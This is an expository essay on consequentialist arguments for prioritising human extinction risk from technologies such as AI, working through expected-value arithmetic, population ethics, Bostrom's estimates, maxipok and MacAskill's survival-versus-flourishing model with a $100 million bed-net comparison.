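# Consequentialism and the priority of extinction risks from new technologies

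## The argument and the choice it is meant to settle

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an action depends only on the value of its consequences. Many consequentialists conclude that lowering the risk of human extinction should come before most other ways of doing good. They worry most about dangers from new technologies, such as engineered viruses and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They reason that if humanity survives, far more people may live after this century than are alive now, and extinction would prevent all of those lives. A small cut in the probability of extinction may therefore do more good than a large and certain benefit to people who need help today. Critics answer that this reasoning excuses neglecting poverty and disease, and could also excuse worse things.

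The argument combines ethical and factual claims, and a reader can accept some of them while rejecting others. Distinguishing them requires a few terms.

### The terms

Suppose a doctor who has promised to meet a friend for lunch stops on the way to treat a stranger's broken leg. For a consequentialist, the promise counts only through its effects, such as the friend's annoyance and some loss of trust, which matter much less than treating the leg. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* lists eleven claims within classic utilitarianism, the best-known consequentialist theory, and most pairs of them are logically independent. Someone can judge acts by their results and still deny that people must always do the best thing available, that the goodness of an outcome is a sum, or that everyone's interests count wherever and whenever they live. The usual case for putting extinction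 risk first relies on all three of these claims as well as on judging acts by their results, so a consequentialist can reject it.

Nobody knows in advance how an action will turn out, but we can judge it by its expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A rescue with a 10 per cent chance of saving 50 people, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of five lives, which is higher than that of a rescue certain to save four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus has a freak accident and the runaway dies. Alice acted wrongly if actual consequences determine whether an act is right, but rightly if expected consequences do. The argument about extinction depends on expected consequences, since nobody will observe the catastrophe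 that a safety programme prevented.

Philosophers also disagree about which lives to include in the sum. On the total view, an outcome is better the greater the sum of well-being in it, whoever has it and whenever they live. If a couple decide against having a child who would have been happy, and nobody else is affected, the outcome is therefore worse. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only for people who exist or will exist anyway, so the couple have made nothing worse. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent everyone who might have come later. Both views count the deaths as a loss, but only the total view also counts the lives that never begin, which would make up nearly all of the loss if humanity's future would otherwise be long. The total view also seems to imply that a government should withhold free contraceptives whenever a larger and poorer population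 would contain more well-being in total, which many utilitarians themselves find implausible.

Extinction risk is the probability that humanity dies out within a stated period, such as this century. Existential risk is broader, covering both extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed everyone would fall under both terms. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) describes a dictatorship that uses AI police and an AI army to make itself permanent, which would be an existential catastrophe with billions of survivors. Writers on AI often blur the distinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that both worried researchers and their critics used "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. It proposes that "existential risk" in the AI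 debate should mean mainly the risk of extinction. It is safer to keep the terms separate in calculations, because an estimate of existential risk can be much higher than an estimate of extinction risk from the same cause.

The last term is longtermism. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) describes it as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, or in its strong form, the dominant one. Longtermists think in thousands or millions of years, rather than the several decades that pension reformers plan for. If humanity lasted as long as a typical mammalian species, it would have more than 200,000 years left. Longtermism and the priority of extinction risk are separate positions. A longtermist might care more about how well future people are governed than about whether they exist, and someone who cares only about people now alive has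 an obvious reason to fear extinction.

### Five premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Humanity's survival is enormously valuable, because of the lives that would follow.
2. Some new technologies threaten that survival.
3. Effort can lower the threat.
4. The benefit lasts: a humanity that gets through the present danger will probably go on for a very long time.
5. We should maximise expected value.

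Therefore, reducing extinction risk should come before most other ways of doing good.

The premises feed a single multiplication. Write Δp for the amount by which a programme lowers the probability of extinction, and V for the value that survival would secure, in lives. The programme's expected benefit is then

Δp × V.

Premises 2 and 3 concern Δp, premises 1 and 4 concern V, and premise 5 turns the product of the two into a reason for action. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that if 100 trillion lives are still to come, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth as much as saving a million lives. Much of the argument's force, and much of the suspicion about it, comes from the fact that a large enough V can make up for a tiny Δp.

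V depends on the quality of future lives as well as their number. Counting those lives as a benefit assumes that they would be good to live on average, and Greaves and MacAskill state this as an assumption. The argument also assumes that the future will be long, which is easy to overlook. The philosopher David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* uses a simple model in which humanity faces the same risk in every century. If that risk is 20 per cent per century, the whole expected future is worth only four centuries of human life, even though the species could last much longer. Surviving this century's danger is therefore worth much less if the next century is equally dangerous.

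For Δp, the amount by which each dollar reduces the risk matters more than the size of the risk. Removing a tiny risk may be worthwhile if the work is cheap, as Greaves and MacAskill argue for the search for dangerous asteroids, but a donation achieves nothing if nobody can lower the risk, however large it is. The reduction per dollar depends on how a technology might cause extinction and on whether research, regulation or preparation would change the outcome.

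The fifth premise is that we should rank options by their expected value and choose the highest. Someone could accept the ranking but think it permissible to choose any option that is good enough. Someone else could accept that people should usually do the best they can, but refuse to let a one-in-a-million chance outweigh thousands of lives that are nearly certain to be saved.

### From nuclear weapons to AI

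Nuclear weapons gave people a plausible means of destroying their own species, and in 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and a group of other scientists warned publicly that a war with hydrogen bombs might do so. The philosopher Derek Parfit made the ethical argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), holding that a war that killed everyone would be many times worse than one that killed 99 per cent. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "maxipok", a rule of thumb to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and in 2003 he argued that total utilitarians should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. The American judge Richard Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to the subject in *Catastrophe* (2004), and Jason Matheny estimated in 2007 what asteroid defence would cost per year of life saved. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) brought the case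 to a wide readership and put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a short statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Its signatories included academics, politicians and philanthropists as well as technology executives, which Swoboda and colleagues cite against the suspicion that only the industry holds this concern.

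### Three conclusions of rising strength

People who accept some version of the argument draw different conclusions from it, some modest and some ambitious. Much confusion comes from defending a modest conclusion with reasons for an ambitious one, or from attacking a modest conclusion as if it were the ambitious one.

The mildest conclusion is that extinction risk deserves more effort than it gets. A government could reach this conclusion by valuing its citizens' lives in the ordinary way and finding that it spends too little on protecting them from the worst disasters. It would not have to rank extinction risk against other causes, just as a city council can decide to spend more on fire safety without deciding that fires matter more than cancer.

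A stronger conclusion is that work on extinction risk is the best use of the next dollar. This claim compares such work with other uses of money, and it holds only at the margin, because the cheapest opportunities tend to be taken first. By 2012, NASA's Spaceguard Survey had cost $71 million and tracked over 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across. Detecting the remaining asteroids of more than ten kilometres might cost up to a further $1.2 billion, and by Greaves and MacAskill's figures, each of those dollars would add well under a thousandth as much safety as each dollar spent earlier. They are not sure that strong longtermism would still be true if a tenth of world output already went to the most valuable long-term work.

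The strongest conclusion is that reducing extinction risk outranks all present harms. This follows only if reducing the risk does more good than relieving any kind of present suffering, at every level of spending, and if no duty to people alive now falls outside the calculation. The thesis that Thorstad examines in *High risk, low reward* is weaker. It holds that the best available ways to reduce existential risk have astronomical value, not that every dollar spent for that purpose does. Greaves and MacAskill claim that the benefits to the far future are many times larger than those on offer to people today, but they deny that the benefits to people today are small in absolute terms.

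### The $100 million comparison

A concrete hypothetical choice helps test the claim about the next dollar. A foundation has $100 million and two ways to spend it.

- It can buy insecticide-treated bed nets for families in places where malaria is common. At a stipulated cost of $5,000 per life, the nets save 20,000 people.
- It can fund a programme against the risks from new technologies. The programme lowers the probability that humanity goes extinct this century by one in a million.

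The reduction is absolute, so the programme would lower a risk of 1 per cent to 0.9999 per cent. The comparison excludes side effects, both whatever the rescued children go on to do and any smaller disasters the programme might prevent.

The $5,000 figure is a round number close to actual estimates. GiveWell, an American organisation that looks for cost-effective charities, estimates an average of $5,500 per life saved for the money it directed to the Against Malaria Foundation's nets in 2022–2024, according to its *Our Top Charities*. At that price $100 million saves about 18,200 people. In May 2026 GiveWell approved $276 million for net campaigns in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and expected them to avert 67,000 deaths, according to its *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026). That is about $4,100 per death averted, or some 24,300 lives for $100 million. The grant is the largest GiveWell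 has made, so it is also relevant to whether nets can absorb so much money at once, though GiveWell is uncertain whether other funders will cut back in response. The grant's estimated cost-effectiveness varies almost fourfold between the 25th and 75th percentiles of GiveWell's sensitivity analysis. The 20,000 is therefore an estimate, but it is supported by trials, surveys and mortality data.

The one-in-a-million figure is invented. No trial supports it, and there is no record of past extinctions of technological species from which to estimate a frequency. It does match what follows from assumptions in Greaves and MacAskill. They suppose that AI carries at least a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction over the coming century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would remove at least 1 per cent of that risk. Multiplying the two gives a reduction of 0.001 per cent,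 or one in 100,000. If the effect shrinks in proportion to the spending, $100 million gives a reduction of one in a million. This match doesn't confirm the figure, because Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, and their figure covers existential risk as a whole. Their estimate for the Spaceguard Survey, for which they had more data, is about one in two billion per $100 million, some two thousand times smaller.

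On the most cautious of Greaves and MacAskill's three estimates, humanity stays on Earth for another 10,000 centuries with 10 billion lives in each, or 100 trillion lives in total. Multiplying that by the invented figure of one in a million gives 100 million lives, 5,000 times as many as the nets save. Using either of GiveWell's estimates instead of the stipulated cost of saving a life changes the ratio only to about 5,500 or 4,100.

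The two options tie when V, the value that survival would secure, equals 20,000 divided by one in a million, which is 20 billion lives. Roughly eight billion people are alive now, so the nets have the higher expected value if only the deaths of present people count, each as one life lost. The programme has the higher expected value if the sum also includes even a few later generations of today's size, provided their lives are good.

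## How the loss from extinction is valued

Whether the programme in the $100 million comparison does more good than the nets depends on whether future people should count and how many of them there could be.

### Parfit's three outcomes

Parfit closed *Reasons and Persons* by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Hardly anyone disputes that this order runs from best to worst. Parfit thought the gap in value between the two wars was very much larger than the gap between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, though he expected most people to think the first gap was larger.

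If only deaths count, the popular answer is right that killing the first 99 per cent of people is a greater loss than killing the last 1 per cent. With eight billion people alive, the first 99 per cent is 7.92 billion deaths, and killing everyone adds only 80 million more. Parfit also counted the future that survivors make possible. In a passage quoted in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013), he reasons that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, whereas civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that possible history lasted a day, we would be less than a second into it. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Andreas Mogensen points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and early. Extinction seems to differ in that nobody would outlive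 those who die.

Parfit's answer depends on the 80 million survivors recovering. If they never rebuilt and died out after a few centuries, the two wars would be much closer in value. Bostrom thinks that civilisation would probably recover even from a complete collapse, and that anyone who predicts otherwise should explain what would prevent it.

Parfit was right that most people don't share his view. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported an experiment in which researchers asked 1,251 members of the British public variations on his question. One group compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter of that group thought the difference between the two catastrophes was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and the smaller one. Most people in the research still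 thought extinction was bad and wanted to prevent it. The answers don't show that Parfit's view is mistaken, since people may have counted only the deaths or doubted that the future would be good.

### How many lives

Bostrom gives three numerical estimates of the loss, using the total view and assuming that lives usually have positive value.

Bostrom's smallest estimate ignores space travel. If Earth supports a billion people at a time for a billion years, they will live a total of 10¹⁸ years (a 1 followed by 18 zeros), or 10¹⁶ lives of 100 years each. Bostrom is much more cautious about population than about time, since a billion people is an eighth of the present population. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 100 trillion lives, or 10¹⁴, assumes ten times as many people living at once, for a thousandth as long. The astronomer Carl Sagan and the atmospheric scientist Richard Turco estimate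 about 10¹⁵ people, which is between the other two figures. In a passage that *How bad would it be to cause human extinction?* quotes, they suppose that humanity lasts ten million years, like a typical successful species.

Bostrom's figure for biological humans spread through space is 10³⁴ years of life, which can be roughly reconstructed from the inputs he lists in a note. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, our descendants could reach only galaxies within a certain distance, which he takes to be about 15 billion light years. That region contains ordinary matter with the mass of about 3 × 10²¹ suns. Bostrom uses a "luminosity ratio" of about 100 for stars, and if this means one star for every 100 solar masses of matter, there are 3 × 10¹⁹ stars. He supposes that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years. Multiplying 3 × 10¹⁶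 planets by 10¹⁸ years of life on each gives 3 × 10³⁴, which rounds down to his figure. That figure equals 10³² lives of 100 years each. Bostrom concedes that the inputs about stars and planets are debatable, but changing them by a few powers of ten would still leave an astronomical number.

The largest estimate assumes that most future minds will run on computers. Bostrom assumes that one star can power 10⁴² operations per second and that a human brain performs 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ minds at once. Stars last five billion years on average. With the same number of stars as before, this gives about 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. The most important assumption is the philosophical one that these minds would be conscious and their lives would count as much as ours. Bostrom describes a rich future populated by machines without consciousness as one way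 humanity could fail.

All three figures describe what humanity could achieve, but V should be what we expect it to achieve. If humanity avoids catastrophe now but has only a 1 per cent chance of lasting a billion years, and otherwise dies out soon afterwards, 10¹⁶ potential lives become 10¹⁴ expected ones. Bostrom does not reduce the Earth-only figure in this way. He could answer that it already leaves out space settlement and computer minds, and that a small chance of either would more than make up for the reduction. The arithmetic is correct, but most of the value would then depend on the least certain scenarios.

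### What a tiny reduction is worth

Bostrom draws two striking comparisons from these figures. Using 10¹⁶ lives, he claims that lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. A percentage point is 10⁻², so a millionth of one is 10⁻⁸, and

10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives.

That is 100 million, as he claims.

The other comparison starts from 10⁵² lives and gives that estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, which leaves 10⁵⁰ expected lives. Bostrom then considers a reduction in risk of a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. The product is

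10⁻²⁰ × 10⁵⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

The paper, however, puts the benefit at a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives, which is 10¹¹ × 10⁹, or 10²⁰ lives. This figure is too small by a factor of ten billion. Correcting it strengthens Bostrom's conclusion, but it is uncomfortable that an error this large does not change his recommendation. When V is this large, almost any estimate of Δp leads to the same advice.

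Bostrom also suggests that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk might be worth more than a guaranteed benefit such as saving a billion lives. The Earth-only estimate of 10¹⁶ lives doesn't support a claim this strong. A billion divided by 10¹⁶ is one in ten million, so any smaller reduction in risk is worth less than a billion lives. His claim depends on the larger estimates, and he notes that very small probabilities raise unsolved problems for this kind of ethics.

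### Why safety comes before speed

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) begins with an apparent reason to settle space quickly. Stars are already burning energy that could sustain happy lives. Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could support 10²³ biological humans. Each second of delay in settling it therefore loses more than ten trillion possible lives, or about 10²⁹ if minds can run on computers. By this estimate, settling it one second sooner would do more good than almost any charity.

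Bostrom then shows why a total utilitarian should nevertheless put safety first. Suppose the settled region would support r lives per year and its resources would last for T years. A delay of d years costs r × d lives. Lowering the risk of never getting there by Δp gains Δp × r × T lives. The two are equal when

d = Δp × T.

The number of lives per year cancels out, so the delay that a given reduction in risk would justify depends only on the length of the future, T. Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is one billion years, reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of ten million years, and Bostrom's own figure is over ten million. A reduction of one in a million, like the one in the $100 million comparison, would justify a delay of 1,000 years. The formula assumes that a life counts equally whenever it occurs, though Bostrom thinks his conclusion could still hold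 with some discounting of the future.

A more serious limitation is that it also assumes waiting is safe. If humanity faces a one-in-a-million risk of extinction each year until some technology ends that risk, a single year's delay cancels the whole gain. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air, burning through its fuel. Hovering to save fuel would only postpone the crash, so the best policy is to keep enough thrust to escape the Earth's gravity. Someone can therefore accept long delays for the sake of safety without thinking that slower is always safer.

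### Maxipok and maximin

In 2003 Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians. His 2013 paper makes a more guarded recommendation, maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without existential catastrophe. He denies that the rule holds absolutely, since there are other moral ends, and it doesn't require anyone to break a promise or neglect a child. He offers it to people acting from "an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole", to help them choose between projects, because altruism is too scarce to waste on ineffective ones.

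People sometimes confuse maxipok with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Suppose a government can spend its budget either on a safety programme that cuts the risk of extinction from 2 per cent to 1 per cent or on a festival. Extinction is the worst case either way, but people would have a better time before it with the festival, so maximin favours the festival. Maxipok favours the safety programme because it makes extinction less likely. Bostrom rejects maximin because we can never eliminate existential risk entirely, so following the rule would mean always acting as if extinction were imminent.

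Besides extinction, maxipok covers permanent stagnation, a technologically advanced future that is irreparably bad, and a good future that later falls into ruin. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, whatever its biology, so the end of our species wouldn't always be a catastrophe in his sense. If an AI killed everyone and then created vast numbers of conscious, flourishing minds, a total utilitarian would count eight billion deaths but little of the astronomical loss. Maxipok treats all OK outcomes alike. MacAskill and Assadi reject the rule in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) because many actions could improve the long-term future without making catastrophe less likely.

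### What other theories of population imply

All the figures so far assume the total view. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguishes three positions on human extinction. On equivalence views, extinction is only as bad as the suffering and deaths it involves. On further-loss views, something else makes it worse, such as the absence of future people. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity came to an end. A theory of population can support different positions depending on how good future lives would be.

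On the average view, for example, an outcome is better the higher the average well-being of everyone who ever lives. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived so far, with an average lifetime well-being of 10 points, and that 10¹⁶ future people would average 20. Survival would raise the overall average from 10 to almost 20. It would do the same with 10⁵² future people, so there is no astronomical benefit to multiply by Δp. The programme in the $100 million comparison would raise the expected average by about 10 millionths of a point. The nets would give 20,000 children about ten points each, which raises the average over 100 billion people by 2 millionths of a point. The nets would raise it even less if many more people are still to come. The programme still does more good, but only because the example makes future lives much better than past ones, and only by a modest factor if humanity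 is likely to end soon. If future people would average 9, extinction would be the better outcome, even if all of them would be glad to be alive. Parfit objected that we shouldn't need to study ancient Egypt to decide whether to have children, as this view implies.

Critical-level theorists keep the sum but set a higher standard for adding to it. A new life improves the outcome only if its well-being exceeds some positive level, c. If n future people would have an average well-being of w, together they contribute

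n × (w − c).

Critical-level utilitarianism values each life at its welfare minus a critical level, c, so it is the same as the total view when c is 0. A positive c avoids the conclusion that a huge population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller, happier one, but the stakes remain astronomical. If c is 2 and future lives average 10, survival keeps 80 per cent of the value it had on the total view. If they average 1, survival is a disaster on the same enormous scale, even though the people have lives worth living. A critical-level theorist therefore needs to be more confident than a total utilitarian that the future will go well before giving priority to survival.

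Person-affecting views remove most of the astronomical value, because they count future people only if those people will exist whatever we do. Few will, Bostrom explains in *Astronomical Waste*, because any action with large effects on the future also changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so different people come into existence. The people who count are therefore mainly those alive now. In a sudden extinction they would each lose about 40 years of life on average, a disaster that Bostrom places in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. He concludes that existential risk is very important for a person-affecting utilitarian but does not dominate everything else. However, if there is even a 1 per cent chance that medical advances will let some people now alive enjoy a future in space, they have an enormous amount to lose from extinction. They would also lose it by dying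 of old age before the technology arrived, so a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh speed against safety.

Milder versions of the view give future people some weight, but less than people who already exist. This changes the $100 million comparison very little. The two options tie if extinction counts as the loss of 20 billion lives. Extinction would kill eight billion people, so the loss of future people has to count for as much as another 12 billion lives. If there would be 10¹⁶ future people, each needs only about a millionth of the weight of a person alive now.

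### Happy lives, miserable lives

Many people believe that we have a reason not to create a child who would suffer terribly all her life, but no matching reason to create a happy one. Philosophers call this the asymmetry. It is common sense for a couple deciding whether to have a baby, but applied to the whole species it can favour extinction. If one in a thousand of 10¹⁶ future lives would be miserable, there would be 10¹³ miserable lives, more than a thousand times the number of people alive today. Their misery would count against survival, and if happiness counts for nothing, the happy lives could not outweigh it. A defender of the asymmetry can avoid this conclusion by letting happy lives cancel out miserable ones without adding any value beyond that. Future lives then have a total value of zero at best, and the case for preventing extinction rests on the people who would die.

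A related idea is that adding a happy person makes an outcome neither better nor worse. The philosopher John Broome objected that this kind of neutrality is "greedy", meaning that it can stop harms elsewhere from making an outcome worse. Extinction would involve eight billion deaths, which are bad, and the absence of trillions of future people, which is supposed to be neutral. If neutral means that we can't rank outcomes with and without those people, the absence of so many could keep us from saying that extinction is worse than survival, despite the deaths.

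### What is wrong with extinction if unborn people lose nothing

Some philosophers accept that nobody is worse off for never having existed, and look for other reasons to prevent extinction. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two such reasons. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and the proper response is to sustain it. Someone who wants to save a dying language needn't want as many speakers as possible. Similarly, someone who values humanity in this way could be satisfied with a small population that endured.

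Frick's answer makes extinction worse than the deaths alone, but leaves open how much worse. For the programme to beat the nets, we would have to value humanity's continuation as highly as 12 billion lives, in addition to the eight billion deaths. Someone might well value it that highly, but they don't have to, because Frick's answer doesn't calculate the value by multiplying future lives.

In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) criticises theories that add a value of this kind to the welfare of future people, arguing that the two are bound to conflict. They obviously conflict if humanity continues but nearly everyone is miserable, because the value of humanity is then a reason to prolong something terrible for the people in it. It is also unclear what has to survive. In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns observes that by "humanity" people seem to mean something more than all the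 humans alive at a given time, almost a corporate body separate from its members. She notes that Frick leaves the question open. Without an answer, we could not use Frick's argument to tell whether anything of final value had been lost if machines inherited our culture after the last human died.

In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Finneron-Burns gives a contractualist account of why extinction would be wrong. Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if it violates principles that no one could reasonably reject, and that only individual people can raise objections. She considers four possible reasons: extinction would prevent people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or early death, and cause them psychological trauma. She accepts only the last two, which are harms to existing people. A pandemic that killed everyone would therefore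 be a terrible wrong, but these reasons would give no one grounds to complain if everyone freely decided not to have children and nobody suffered as a result.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply to both philosophers. They draw on Parfit's later suggestion that a life can be good for the person who lives it even though never existing would not have been worse for that person. If so, possible people might have a claim to be born, though a weaker one than existing people have to our help. Whether future lives count in this way is the main point at issue between the total view and its rivals. On Finneron-Burns's view they count for nothing, but those who agree with Beard and Kaczmarek can give them some weight, and with 10¹⁶ lives at stake, even a small weight for each adds up to a very large loss.

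Some arguments for survival avoid this dispute. The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes, thinks we owe loyalty to humanity's future as a vast shared project, which includes seeking knowledge and a more just society. Bostrom also suggests that we may have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us. These are good reasons to care about extinction, but like Frick's, they don't quantify how much it matters, so they support taking it seriously more clearly than ranking it above malaria.

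### The comparison with 10¹⁶ lives

If we accept the total view and assume that future lives would be good, we can use Bostrom's Earth-only estimate of 10¹⁶ lives in the $100 million comparison. Multiplying it by a one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk gives 10¹⁰ (ten billion) expected lives, 500,000 times the 20,000 that the nets save. Each row of the table shows the same programme under a different assumed future.

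| Assumed future | Future lives | Expected lives from the programme | Multiple of the nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million years on Earth (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10¹⁴ | 10⁸ | 5,000 |
| Ten million years on Earth (Sagan and Turco) | 10¹⁵ | 10⁹ | 50,000 |
| A billion years on Earth (Bostrom) | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁰ | 500,000 |
| Biological humans in reachable space (Bostrom) | 10³² | 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²¹ |
| Minds run on computers (Bostrom) | 10⁵² | 10⁴⁶ | 5 × 10⁴¹ |

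With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the programme would still match the nets if it lowered the risk by only one in 500 billion. But the comparison leaves out the effects of whatever the rescued children go on to do. If saving 20,000 children changed the probability of extinction by more than one in 500 billion, up or down, that side effect would matter more than the children's lives. Bostrom similarly says that the indirect effect of saving a billion people on existential risk would almost certainly be larger than the direct benefit, and could be positive or negative. A total utilitarian who takes these figures at face value is therefore unsure about the nets as well, since their most important consequence is a change in risk too small for any trial to detect.

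## Whether survival is the right thing to maximise

The calculations so far have held the value of the future fixed and varied only the chance of reaching it. For a consequentialist, though, survival is valuable only because of what follows it. If the future we are heading for is much worse than it could be, improving it might do more good than making it more likely.

### Survival times flourishing

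MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, turn this thought into a simple model. Let S be the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century. Let F, for "flourishing", be the value we should expect the future to have if we do avoid one, as a fraction of the best future we could feasibly achieve. The expected value of the future is then roughly

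S × F.

S covers existential catastrophes of every kind, not only extinction.

Suppose that the chance of survival, S, is 80 per cent, and that the future if we survive, F, is worth 10 per cent of the best possible one. The expected value is then 0.08. Making survival certain raises it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the surviving future as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, raises it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, gets the same ratio from these inputs and says they are close to his own views. On these figures, raising F from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing the 20 per cent risk entirely.

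In general the ratio is

S(1 − F) ÷ F(1 − S),

which equals 1 when S and F are the same. Whichever number is lower leaves more room for improvement. With S at 99 per cent and F at 1 per cent, the ratio is 9,801. With S at 80 per cent and F at 90 per cent it is less than a half, so survival becomes the bigger problem. The result therefore depends heavily on F, which nobody has measured. MacAskill thinks F is low because even a society like ours without its worst flaws might fall far short of the best we could achieve. Someone who thinks that a peaceful, happy world is about as good as things can get would choose a much higher figure.

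The ratio also compares complete solutions, which no foundation can buy. In the $100 million comparison, cutting the risk by one in a million raises the expected value of the future by 0.000001 × 0.1, or one ten-millionth. To match that, a rival programme would have to raise F from 10 per cent to 10.0000125 per cent. This is a small increase, but we have no better evidence about what $100 million would do to F than about what it would do to S. MacAskill regards doubts about whether we can improve F at all as the strongest argument against his view. He claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

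Those doubts came up repeatedly in a March 2025 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do as much good as they can. In the *Discussion Thread*, several participants thought that improving the future mattered more but that reducing the risk of extinction was easier. One of them added that visions of the future that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad today, so it is safer to ensure there is a future than to shape it. MacAskill shares some of this caution. He wants to reach a state where existential risk is very low and many moral views can still flourish, without choosing a particular utopia now.

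He gives two other reasons for shifting effort towards F. Most people already have selfish reasons to fear a catastrophe, so the quality of the distant future gets less attention. And a world that only just escapes extinction is more likely than most to be badly coordinated, so saving it secures a future worth less than average.

### What maxipok has to assume

Following maxipok could do harm because it treats all futures without an existential catastrophe alike. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an invented example. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons create a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would lock in more authoritarian control and make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all future times.

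To compare the options, write P for the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K for the value of the future if we do. With subscript x for the action and b for doing nothing, the action changes expected value by

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the change in the quality of the surviving future. If K_b is 1, the first term for the world government is 0.01 and the second is -0.05, a net loss of 0.04. Maxipok still favours the government, because the rule depends only on the first term. However, the example leaves out risk after this century. If bioterrorists would go on threatening extinction for centuries, the government's protection could easily be worth 5 per cent of the future's value.

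MacAskill and Assadi argue that maxipok needs a further assumption, which they call Dichotomy: possible futures fall into two clusters, one with little or no value and one with very high value, with hardly anything in between, and nothing we do can move the future outside those clusters. If so, we can make a large difference only by making the good cluster more likely. If the futures in which we survive vary widely in value, improving them could matter as much as making survival more likely.

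### Would surviving civilisations end up equally good?

One reason to believe Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation might gradually reach a near-best state. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is morally best and not care, or avoid learning it for fear of being persuaded. They also consider the more hopeful argument that people soon run out of selfish uses for money, so in a very rich future even a weak wish to do good might direct most spending. But some selfish desires have no such limit, as when many people each want to be the richest, and people who sincerely wish to do good could still be mistaken about what is good and, for example, fill the galaxy with temples to the wrong god.

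Another reason to prioritise survival is that goodness might have an upper limit. If a happy civilisation of 100 billion people is already close to the limit, most futures without a catastrophe could be near-best. The limit would have to be low enough for most surviving futures to approach it, but high enough that we haven't already reached it. It is also hard to place a similar limit on badness, since ten times as many beings in agony seems about ten times as bad. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this asymmetry undermines the case for survival. Roughly 10²² star systems are within reach, so a future that filled them all with suffering could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a minuscule chance of such a future would then make survival bad in expectation.

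Dichotomy might also be true if the best use of resources were vastly better than nearly anything else people are likely to do with them, because a future that missed it would be almost worthless by comparison. Evidence from human experience is mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that the most intense experiences might be far more intense than ordinary ones. But the perceived intensity of light, sound and weight rises much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work similarly. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which is reasonable because neither finding is much evidence about minds very different from ours.

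Their most persuasive objection applies even if the best uses of space are extraordinarily good. Different groups may control different parts of space, and some may use their share well while others waste it. The future could then have anywhere from almost none to all of its possible value, and a small change in who controls what would change the total. They also argue that uncertainty about Dichotomy counts against relying on it, because averaging a two-cluster forecast with one that spreads futures evenly gives substantial probability to futures in the middle.

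The best defence of Dichotomy uses the division of space in the opposite way. In the comments on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper on the same forum, one reader imagines vast numbers of territories instead of a few. Some would go well and others badly, but the average would hardly vary between futures, just as the proportion of heads hardly varies between sets of a million coin tosses. Nearly all surviving futures would be about equally good in total, and our main task would be to survive until the division. The argument works if the territories develop independently. If they all inherit their laws from one treaty, or their values from a few AI developers, decisions taken before the division could change the average.

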